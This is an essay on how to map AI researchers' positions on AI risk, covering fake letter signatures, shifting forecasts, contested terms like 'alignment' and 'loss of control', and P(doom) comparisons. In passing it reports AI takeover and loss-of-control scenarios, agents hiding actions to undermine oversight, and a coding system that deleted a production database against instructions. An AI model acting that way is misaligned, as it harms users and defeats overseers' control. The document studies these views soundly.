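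Altman did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter, although his name and Bill Gates's were on the list before publication. Gorrell asked the institute about the two names for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, replied that both signatures "were fake" and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name reappeared once the letter was public, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that he hadn't signed. He later criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

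Amodei's entry is almost certainly wrong too, although there is no similar denial to confirm it. Lists of notable signatories leave him out. When Kahn reported on the letter, Anthropic's spokesperson said only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. Kahn named the heads of two smaller AI companies among the signers, and would very likely have named Amodei, the head of Anthropic, if he had signed.

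Of the five entries, three are right, one is false and one is very probably false. Someone who copied them into a map would have recorded two heads of leading AI companies as accepting a pause that neither had endorsed. The compilers may have relied on an early version of the list, or confused the letter with the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from May 2023, which Altman did sign, as did many other leading figures who had not signed the letter. Both entries were still there when someone last edited the page in March 2024, almost a year after Aguirre had called Altman's signature fake.

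Other names on the letter were also false. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* relays a report in The Guardian that the false names included China's president, Xi Jinping, and LeCun. LeCun publicly said he did not support the letter, and AI Impacts quotes him comparing the call for delay to "a new wave of obscurantism". A mapmaker who trusted the raw list would have recorded him as both supporting and opposing the letter. Aguirre said the institute had verified the top names but lacked the capacity to check the whole list. The signer or their employer therefore needs to confirm a signature before it goes into a cell, and it is a separate question what a genuine signature shows about the signer's beliefs.

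### What people say in private

Published statements may also differ systematically from what people think. In 2015, Slate Star Codex quoted Stuart Russell's remark that senior colleagues were privately taking AI risk seriously. Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, gave a similar account. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought that neither was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that people in the industry soften their words for the press but "express fear privately".

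Reports differ on whom Coxon meant. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* attributes the habit to "executives". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* has the fuller version, "many executives and senior researchers". The shorter version omits "many" and also the researchers, whose positions the map is meant to show.

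Two of Coxon's former colleagues responded in public, International Business Times reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That is a longer period than Coxon gave when he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. These replies are decent evidence that worry is common inside Anthropic, but weaker evidence for what Coxon said about the press, which neither reply addressed in the parts reported.

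Neither Russell nor Coxon named anyone, so their remarks can't fill any cells. Both had a reason to stress hidden agreement, since Russell was trying to persuade other academics and Coxon was resigning in protest. They could still be right. A statement on the pace of AI development, open to employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,134 signatories by late July 2026, and 267 of them, nearly a quarter, withheld their names even though they had chosen to sign.

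Reports of private views are best kept out of the cells and put in a note on the whole map that also gives the likely direction of the error. A private view can go in a cell once the person states it publicly, as Hubinger did.

### Two researchers who changed their views

Bengio's views on losing control of AI changed a great deal between 2018 and 2026. In a 2018 book of interviews, quoted by AI Impacts, he says he is not concerned about warnings of an existential threat from superintelligence, and that such scenarios "are not realistic". But the words describing what he isn't concerned about are in square brackets, so an editor supplied them, probably from the interviewer's question. Bengio also limited his answer to the science as it stood and as far as he could foresee it.

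By March 2023 he had signed the pause letter. That May he told the Financial Times that if experts disagree, "it means we don't know" whether AI could be dangerous, so people must act to protect themselves. He now accepted that action was needed, though he said he was uncertain about the danger. International Business Times reports that in March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that deploying models that could evade human control was unacceptable, and that such models were "on the horizon".

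For the claim "AI that people cannot control is a realistic danger in the foreseeable future", his row would hold "rejects" for 2018, "undecided" for May 2023 and "accepts" for March 2026. Part of the change was about timing. In a TED talk he said that people had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but it might take only a few years. Someone who revises their estimate that much can change position on a claim about the foreseeable future without changing their mind about how a catastrophe would happen.

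Christiano's change is harder to measure, because people disagree about where he started. In the discussion under his statement, a commenter who had followed the field since about 2010 remembered him as the leading proponent of the view that alignment was relatively easy, with Yudkowsky as the leading pessimist. The 2019 interviews with relatively optimistic researchers also included him. But someone else in the discussion quoted an essay Christiano first published in 2016, in which he was "extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble. Both descriptions can be accurate, since he could think that things would probably go well and still find the remaining risk far too high.

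In the 2026 statement, he marks the change with the words "I now believe". He cites the recent growth in AI's capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He also worries that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He says this had long seemed possible in theory, and that recent incidents suggest it is more than theoretical.

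A careful map would therefore show a new position for Christiano on "people could lose control of AI within three years" but not on "training for reward could lead AI to seek power", because by his own account he already took the second possibility seriously. A single "worried about AI" column would merge the two claims.

### The dates in AI 2027

*AI 2027* publishes its revisions, so its row is unusually easy to fill. It gives a median date, which means it gives equal odds to the event happening before or after that date.

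| Statement | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Thomas Larsen | What the date is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 | Strong AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 | Strong AGI |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner than three months before | About 1.5 years sooner than three months before | Not given | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | Not given | The same, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible |

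None of the three had a median of 2027 when they published the scenario *AI 2027*. They considered the scenario plausible but faster than they expected, so anyone who filled in the cells from the title would have got all three medians wrong. The later revisions also confused people, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings after news articles about their new dates. Their forecasting website had used Lifland's settings by default, and they switched to Kokotajlo's to reduce the confusion.

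In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates moved closer to the present. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both relied heavily on time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. They had estimated that these horizons double every 5.5 months. Based on a revised test and newer models, Kokotajlo cut the estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

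These are real changes of view, and the AI Futures Project gives the reasons for them. The August revision, by contrast, made all the dates assume that nobody slows AI down. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters admit that they had never been clear about whether their earlier dates allowed for governments or companies doing so. Their supporting documents implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. A forecaster who expected regulation to cause a two-year delay could now give a date two years earlier without having changed any belief about AI.

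A forecasting model's output can differ from its author's own view. For a coding milestone similar to the Automated Coder, the model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes in the model. In August 2026, Kokotajlo moved the new model's date for the Automated Coder only one month earlier. A mapmaker has no standard correction to apply, so the cell should hold the date the person endorses.

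### A forecast that lasted eleven months

A statement can also go out of date even if the people who made it say nothing more. In the November 2025 essay in Asterisk, forecasters who disagreed sharply about the long term agreed that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did when the essay was published. They expected that humans would still do most jobs and that AI would "not be able to independently discover new science".

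The last part failed in October 2026, when Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The result was part of a wave of AI results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months during that wave.

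The refutation was new, important, and produced by an AI acting alone, which most readers would have taken the forecast to rule out. An ability that existed in October 2026 is also very unlikely to be missing in early 2029. One objection is that the essay said "science", and that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof. This has some force because the essay doesn't define the word, and a better-worded forecast would have prevented it.

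Each author's entry should stay as "accepts, November 2025", with a note that the forecast failed in October 2026. Their current position should be "not stated", rather than "accepts" or "rejects", until they say something new, because a failed forecast doesn't show what the forecasters believe now. The expectation about jobs needs its own entry, since AI proofs don't refute it.

### Rules for dated cells

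Every cell needs the date the person made the statement, and any forecast also needs its period. In early 2024 Hinton told the Financial Times there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, according to AI Impacts. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, International Business Times reported. A cell with only "10%" would show no change, although the period now ended in 2036 instead of 2044. He has also called such numbers wild guesses, so his thinking may have shifted less than the dates suggest.

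Old entries should stay when new ones are added. If someone had overwritten Kokotajlo's earlier dates in April 2026, readers would have seen his timeline getting shorter, but not that it had first become two years longer. That history helps readers judge whether he responds to evidence in both directions.

Each new entry should also record whether the person's view changed or the question did. If both changed at once, as they may have in August 2026, the answers from the two dates aren't comparable unless the person also answers the old question. A similar problem arises in Narayanan's row. In March 2023 he said, as Kahn reported, that the real dangers of AI did not include the destruction of the human race, and in 2026 he called threats to humanity's existence valid things to worry about. The first remark was about which dangers are real and the second was about what deserves study, so they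 belong in different columns, and the apparent softening isn't evidence that he changed his mind.

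## Turning vague statements into comparable claims

Comparing two people's statements raises the same problem as comparing Narayanan's two remarks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several well-known odds together. Evan Hubinger's figure was for human extinction within a decade, while Dario Amodei's 25%, from the year before, was for things going "really, really badly". Such statements can go in the same column of a table only after someone has rewritten them as comparable claims.

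### Rewriting one sentence

A vague prediction usually leaves open at least one of five things: the outcome, the period, the condition, the probability and the strength of the verb. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Christiano sees "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress in AI "leads to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This prediction is good for practice because readers can check their rewrite against the figures in the statement's footnote.

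*Outcome.* People lose control of AI and can't get it back. This isn't the same as extinction, and Christiano discusses deaths separately.

*Period.* The footnote gives one year and three years for "the very near term", which someone reading the sentence alone might reasonably take to mean five or ten years. A calendar date (here September 2029, three years after the statement) is better than "within three years" because the deadline stays the same for people who answer later.

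The sentence states no *condition*. Christiano has rapid progress in mind as the cause, and his figures seem to allow for the chance that people prevent the disaster, since he calls them "all-things-considered", a phrase he had used in 2023 for estimates that assume people will do their best to reduce the risk. Later in the statement, he says he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. This conditional claim needs its own column, because someone could accept it and still think loss of control is unlikely because they expect nobody to build superintelligence that way.

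The footnote gives a probability of 15% over three years, but Christiano warns that his estimates are neither precise nor stable. In 2023 he wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. A threshold of "at least 15%" would put him exactly on the line, so the claim uses "at least 5%", which leaves room for swings of that size.

Claims about the same outcome can differ in strength. Almost anyone can accept that AI "could" cause a catastrophe, because "could" means only that one is possible. "Will" implies near certainty. "There is a risk" is about as weak as "could" unless the writer gives a probability.

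The rewritten claim is "The chance that people permanently lose control of AI by the end of September 2029 is at least 5%." Christiano accepts it, and other researchers can accept or reject it without having read his statement. The rewrite leaves out his explanation that rapid progress would be the cause, because that belongs with his reasons. Without his footnote, the correct entry for this claim would have been "not stated", because "meaningful" doesn't specify a probability.

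"By default" is harder to rewrite, because it implies a condition that speakers seldom spell out. In a 2023 discussion with Christiano, a commenter put the chance of catastrophe at 95% or more if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 50% with no policy effort, compared to 22% with realistic efforts. The commenter then explained that the condition was that whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient, not that nobody tried. A very high figure is close to true by definition under that condition. Christiano still thought they disagreed about how hard the problem was, and he was probably right, but the gap between 50% and 95% doesn't measure that disagreement. He also doubted that "no effort" was a coherent condition, since a company might fix much of the problem just to make a good product.

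### What readers understand by "likely"

A standard table for translating words like "meaningful" may misrepresent what a writer meant, because people can mean different things by the same word. Intelligence analysts, who hoped for such a table decades ago, had this problem. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for estimates, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how his office had written in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the people who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

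The specialists' estimates differed fourfold even though they had agreed on the text together, so agreement on a jointly written sentence is weak evidence of agreement on the odds. Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take about 12 points.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later adopted a scale of this kind, on which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" means above 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how ordinary readers understood sentences that used the scale, with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their readings improved when the sentence included the numerical range next to the word.

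So even an official scale doesn't control how readers understand the words, and AI researchers giving interviews haven't adopted any scale. Entering 66% for someone who told a podcast that takeover was "likely" would be a mistake. "Above 50%" is a fairly safe rewrite of "likely", but not of "a serious possibility", as Kent's colleagues showed.

### Banning the contested word

Some disputes continue after everyone has given a number, because the parties use a word differently. The philosopher William James gave the example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel move, but they can disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back.

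David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the contested word and look for some part of the original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about facts; otherwise, it was probably only about the word. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet, for example, will struggle to find an astronomical fact they disagree on. Chalmers makes an exception for words so basic, possibly including "good", that a language may have no other way to express the issue.

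When each side can define the word, he suggests replacing it with two numbered versions. If one person thinks freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁) and another thinks it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom₂), they can ask whether they disagree about freedom₁ or freedom₂. They may find a real dispute about which kind of freedom moral responsibility requires.

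The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another, so a mapmaker can't test the word "alignment" once and apply the result to everybody. Chalmers also describes merely verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. This is a particular danger in a position map, because nobody has a reason to investigate two cells that match.

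### "Alignment"

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify three things that machine learning researchers mean by the word:

| Meaning | An AI system is misaligned if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | It falls short of doing what people want it to do | A chatbot makes up facts |
| Social judiciousness | Its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society | A recommender system gets the clicks its designers wanted but makes users addicted |
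| Takeover avoidance | It works towards undesirable effects in the real world | A system hides its real goal until people can no longer stop it |

They also argue that progress in one sense can be a setback in another. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up makes it more reliable and limits misinformation. But people worried about takeover may object unless other safeguards come with it, because a more competent model could also be better at deceiving its overseers. Similarly, training a model so that its written reasoning doesn't look objectionable may teach it to hide its intentions.

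Suppose an engineer says that alignment is going well and a researcher who studies AI takeover says that it is going badly. If they restate their views without the word "alignment", both may agree that chatbots follow instructions better than they did three years ago and that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. If they disagree about nothing else, their dispute is only about what "alignment" means, and a map with an "alignment is going well" column would wrongly record it as a substantive disagreement.

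A vague statement can just as easily make people seem to agree when they don't. Nearly everybody could accept "AI companies should work harder on alignment", including someone who wants less biased hiring software and someone who wants to prevent extinction, but those two people may want to fund quite different work.

Jha and colleagues argue that a factual dispute remains even when people stop using the word "alignment". They reason that since hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, researchers who prefer a different meaning of the word must find takeover implausible. I think "must" is too strong. A researcher could give takeover a 5% chance and still work on bias because it is hurting people now, or because they see no useful way to study systems that don't exist yet. Jha and colleagues do acknowledge that values and methods get mixed up with the factual question. Someone mapping these positions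 can avoid this problem by asking directly how likely each researcher thinks takeover is, instead of inferring it from how they use "alignment".

### "Loss of control"

Christiano's sentence relied on another contested term, "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for a common definition in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, and didn't find one. Some definitions require superintelligence, and others only a "sufficiently capable" machine. Two definitions conflict even though both came out of long consultations with many experts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path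 to regaining control".

The two definitions can classify the same past incident differently. In one incident the report cites, a coding system wiped a company's entire production database after users had told it not to change anything. That arguably counts under the European definition, because the users couldn't reliably direct the system, but not under the other one, because they easily regained control.

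Two officials could agree on every detail of an incident and still argue about whether AI has already "escaped human control." If they dropped the phrase, they would agree that the system disobeyed an instruction and that nobody permanently lost control of it. Christiano and Yann LeCun would probably still disagree without the phrase, since LeCun has long dismissed the kind of irreversible loss of control that Christiano fears.

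But the officials can't ignore their dispute as they could the one about the squirrel. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report certain loss-of-control incidents, so the definition of "loss of control" affects what a company must disclose. Chalmers makes the same point about words in laws and contracts.

Stix and colleagues suggest describing loss of control by degree. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Their scale runs from "deviation", which causes less than about $1.4 billion in harm, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

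This scale separates the wiped database from Christiano's outcome well, but it has gaps. It is meant to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, yet the team used the same cost estimate for both, so the graph can't show a scenario that is mild but unstoppable. The team also left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. A future in which AI systems govern and most people live comfortably therefore has no clear place on the scale, though many researchers would call it a loss of control. Respondents to the Summit survey had similar trouble with the term "permanent human disempowerment". One of them didn't apply it to futures where human preferences still had a major influence.

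A mapmaker can define the term in a note, but many people will read the column heading and skip the note. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a later book chapter, describes Chalmers's method as helpful but raises a related objection, that it assumes people control what their words mean. It is safer to leave "loss of control" out of the heading and write "people can no longer shut down or correct the most capable AI systems, and never regain the ability".

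### One person's several dooms

P(doom) figures are the most tempting statements to compare, because they already look like data. In 2023 Christiano showed how misleading this can be by answering several versions of the question at once, after people had misread some numbers he had given on a podcast. His estimates then were:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Most people die because of an AI takeover, within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
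| Most people die for any reason, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future, within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 22% was the sum of a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over and a 7% chance that later systems, built by AI, do so. The 46% was that 22% plus a 9% chance that most people die in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance that the future is ruined without mass death, for instance by the creation of a permanent dystopia.

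Either 11% or 46% could be accurately quoted as Christiano's P(doom). One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50%. After seeing the list, the reader said their views were closer than expected, though neither of them had changed their mind.

These numbers are out of date and hard to compare with his 2026 figures, because his 2023 periods began when powerful AI arrived and his 2026 periods began on the day he wrote. But they do help interpret the word "could" in his 2026 statement that "most people could die". In 2023 he thought most people would die in about half of takeovers, so his "could" may mean a much higher probability than the word suggests.

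### Hubinger, Hinton and Shlegeris on extinction

The same care can shrink an apparent disagreement between people. The September 2026 figures from Hubinger (above 10%) and Geoffrey Hinton (10%) were both for extinction within a decade. Buck Shlegeris gave about 35% in a 2026 discussion of the Summit survey. In a list of P(doom) figures, Shlegeris would look more than three times as worried as Hinton.

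Shlegeris's 35%, however, was for AI takeover in the next ten years. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's analysis of what would happen to people afterwards. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to human extinction in about 25% of cases and would kill about half of everyone alive on average. He thinks extinction is far from certain because keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such an AI could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them.

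Multiplying the two figures gives Shlegeris's implied chance of extinction:

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

That is about 9%, slightly below the figures from Hubinger and Hinton, so most of the gap came from comparing takeover with extinction.

The 9% may be too high, because Greenblatt counts extinction at any point within 300 years of the takeover, while Hubinger and Hinton were talking about ten years from now. Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from AI systems expanding their industry until the Earth is uninhabitable, and he doesn't estimate how soon that would happen. He gives only about a 5% chance that the takeover itself would wipe everyone out. If only those cases happened within the decade, Shlegeris's implied figure for Hubinger's question would be about 2%. His implied figure is probably between 2% and 9%, and at the low end he would be much less worried about extinction this decade than Hubinger,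 not more.

There is also a smaller mismatch in definitions. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's brain against their will so that they become a very different person. Hubinger probably meant something more ordinary by "kill".

The conversion also only works for someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate that 25% of takeovers would lead to extinction. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. A commenter on his notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. Someone with the commenter's view would expect extinction after most takeovers. If they expected it after 85% of takeovers, a 35% chance of takeover would mean about a 30% chance of extinction. Applying Greenblatt's 25% to everyone's takeover figures would make people appear to agree on extinction only because the conversion assumes they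 agree on what follows a takeover.

A lower threshold can avoid much of this trouble. Hubinger clearly accepts the claim "the chance that AI causes human extinction by September 2036 is above 1%". So does Hinton, who called it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Shlegeris's figures suggest he would probably accept it too, though a map should mark that as an inference. The evidence that either Hinton or Shlegeris would accept the same claim at 10% is much weaker.

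International Business Times mistakenly described Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's 10–25% for civilisational catastrophe and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim", namely that the default trajectory isn't safe. All four men would probably accept that claim, but none of the numbers estimates how likely it is to be true. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is also conditional on someone building superhuman AI with present methods, so he could still put the overall chance of extinction much lower if he expected governments to stop the companies in time.

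### Matching claims from different documents

Arguments are harder to match than probabilities. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* tries to match them with a spreadsheet that links related claims in 14 sources, from Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems to several works from 2023. This is useful because writers keep giving new names to similar ideas, and a newcomer might otherwise count the same concern several times.

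The compilers warn that linked entries are closely related but not identical concepts. They also warn that the sources differ in type, so an entry may be a step in an argument in one source and an item on a list of safety problems in another. Someone who uses a premise in an argument normally accepts it, but someone who lists a problem may only think it deserves research. If a mapmaker copied a spreadsheet row into a position map and marked every cell "accepts", some of the cells would be wrong.

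Richard Ngo wrote or co-wrote three of the 14 sources. If those three agree, it may only show that Ngo is consistent, so it is worth counting people instead of documents. The spreadsheet works best as an index for finding pairs of statements that might be the same claim. Someone still has to read both statements and put them through the five steps.

### Precision the speaker never intended

Someone who distrusts vague statements may trust numbers too much. *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked Hinton in September whether there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He agreed that 10% was not unreasonable and said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The interviewer supplied the outcome, the period and the figure, so entering "Hinton: 10%, extinction, by 2036" would make it look as if he had worked out each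 part himself.

His other figures suggest he hadn't. In an interview reported by Fortune, he gave 10 to 20% for AI taking over, with no time frame. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he gave 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. In the same month as the BBC interview, he gave 10 to 20% for catastrophic harm, also with no time frame, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. The following month, DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang") relayed a Guardian interview in which he gave 10 to 20% for extinction within the next few decades.

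Hinton's figure hardly changes, even though extinction should be less likely than catastrophic harm and the risk should be lower over ten years than over several decades. The simplest explanation is that he uses "10 to 20%" to mean "seriously worrying". He more or less confirmed this in the Guardian interview, saying that he wasn't making a prediction and wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which would be enough to keep anyone from getting in. Axios likewise noted that, inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hinton has also said that he adjusts his figures for what colleagues think, which makes them even harder to interpret.

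Readers outside the labs often take the numbers literally. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* joked under its headline that Hubinger's figure was slightly lower than the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. A football team's odds can be based on many past seasons, but no such record exists for superintelligent systems. Hubinger also wrote "more than 10%", which is only a lower limit, so his estimate could be 12% or 60%.

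A map can include numbers without overstating their precision. Christiano advised readers in 2023 to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, so "roughly 10 to 30%" is a fairer entry than "22%". Shlegeris's implied estimate should stay at 9% rather than the 8.75% that the multiplication gives. It also helps to record who chose each part of a claim, since a figure that a person volunteers is better evidence than one they accept from an interviewer. Hinton's 10% entry could read "called 10% not unreasonable when asked", and the same cell could include his remark that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

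## Recording who agrees, who disagrees and who is silent

A cell can hold Hinton's exact words, but counting positions requires assigning each statement to one of a few fixed categories. Social scientists call this coding. Six codes are enough for most maps. The statements in this table are invented responses to the claim "governments should require a licence to train the most powerful AI models".

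| Code | When to use it | Invented statement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | The person endorses the claim as it stands | "Nobody should train those models without a licence." |
| Accepts with a condition | The person endorses the claim as long as something stays true | "Yes, provided the regulator keeps its technical staff." |
| Undecided | The person has considered the claim and not taken a side | "I keep going back and forth on licences." |
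| Rejects with a condition | The person opposes the claim unless something changes | "Not until we can measure how dangerous a model is." |
| Rejects | The person opposes the claim as it stands | "Licences are a bad idea." |
| Not stated | A search found no statement on the claim | None |

"Yes to licences, if other countries require them" and "no to licences, unless other countries require them" can express the same view, so coders need a rule for conditions. One workable rule is to code what the person wants as things stand. If other countries don't require licences and the speaker doesn't expect them to soon, both statements count as "rejects with a condition". The condition itself also belongs in the cell, because one person may be waiting for a treaty and another for a better safety test.

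Whether a researcher is marked "not stated" depends on the search as well as on what they have published. A "not stated" cell should therefore give the date of the search, and a cell should stay blank if nobody has looked for the researcher's position.

The coder separately marks how directly the text supports the code. A position is *stated* if the person's words mean the same as the claim, and *reworded* if the coder had to supply a missing part, such as the time period. It is *implied* if the person never expressed it but relied on it in an argument. Directness is different from confidence, since people can state a claim tentatively or rely heavily on one they never mention.

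### Hedges, unstated premises and suppositions

Hinton hedged his 10% figure by saying only that it was not unreasonable, so he is best coded as "undecided" on the claim "the chance of extinction within a decade is at least 10%". He is still coded as "accepts" on the claim "the chance is above 1%".

Other hedges express less confidence without changing the person's position. *AI 2027* agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. That still counts as "accepts", and the cell can quote "only barely".

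Unstated premises are harder to record. *Why They Disagree* analyzes an argument the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made on Lex Fridman's podcast, that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. He compared the task to writing the most complex software ever with no bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. The analysis added a premise he didn't state, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. His argument seems to need something like this, so a coder could enter "accepts" and mark it as implied. But he may have been relying on a different premise, that such software *could* never exist, which doesn't depend on the historical record.

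Coders should enter an implied position only if the person's own argument would fail without it. They should not infer one belief from another just because most people who hold the first also hold the second. Someone who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable may well want to ban it, but "superintelligence should be banned" is a separate claim and needs its own cell.

Coders will often be tempted to infer more than this. Of the 1,943 conclusions that *Why They Disagree* extracted from the podcast, 76% relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, but only about 9% of their factual premises, so a map of values will probably contain more implied positions than a map of facts.

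People also accept claims for the sake of argument. For example, the DeepMind team's own threat model justifies recording "accepts" only for a claim that begins "if AI causes an existential catastrophe". The cell for whether a catastrophe is likely should stay "not stated" until the team's members state a position elsewhere. Words like "suppose" and "even if" can signal that a claim is only assumed, but they may come several paragraphs before the sentence the coder is reading.

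### Counting people who have said nothing

Researchers may be silent on a claim because they find it obvious or too silly to discuss, because their employer forbids them to discuss it, or because nobody asked them. An empty cell can therefore belong to someone who would accept the claim or someone who would reject it. Counting silence as agreement or disagreement assigns researchers positions they haven't expressed.

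Suppose a map covers 20 researchers. Nine accept a claim, three reject it, one is undecided and seven have made no statement that anyone could find.

| Treatment of the seven silent researchers | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 9 ÷ 13 | 69% |
| Include them in the total | 9 ÷ 20 | 45% |
| Lower bound: none of them accepts | 9 ÷ 20 | 45% |
| Upper bound: all of them accept | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |

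Including silent people in the total gives the same figure as assuming that none of them accepts the claim. Leaving them out gives a reasonable estimate only if they would split as the 13 who stated a position did. Without evidence for that, the map shows only that between 45% and 80% accept the claim, which doesn't settle whether most do.

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of silent people, here 35 percentage points, so only finding more statements can narrow it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose the same calculation for ambiguous texts, putting them all in one category, then all in the other, and reporting both results.

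### The 97% consensus on climate change

The best-known figure of this kind excludes a very large silent group. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change", and kept 11,944 abstracts. Volunteers rated each abstract on a seven-level scale, from explicit statements that humans are the main cause of recent warming to explicit statements that humans cause less than half of it.

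Two people rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it or where it appeared. They disagreed on 33% of the endorsement ratings at first and on 16% after comparing their reasons. A third person settled the remaining disagreements.

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
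| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | Left out |

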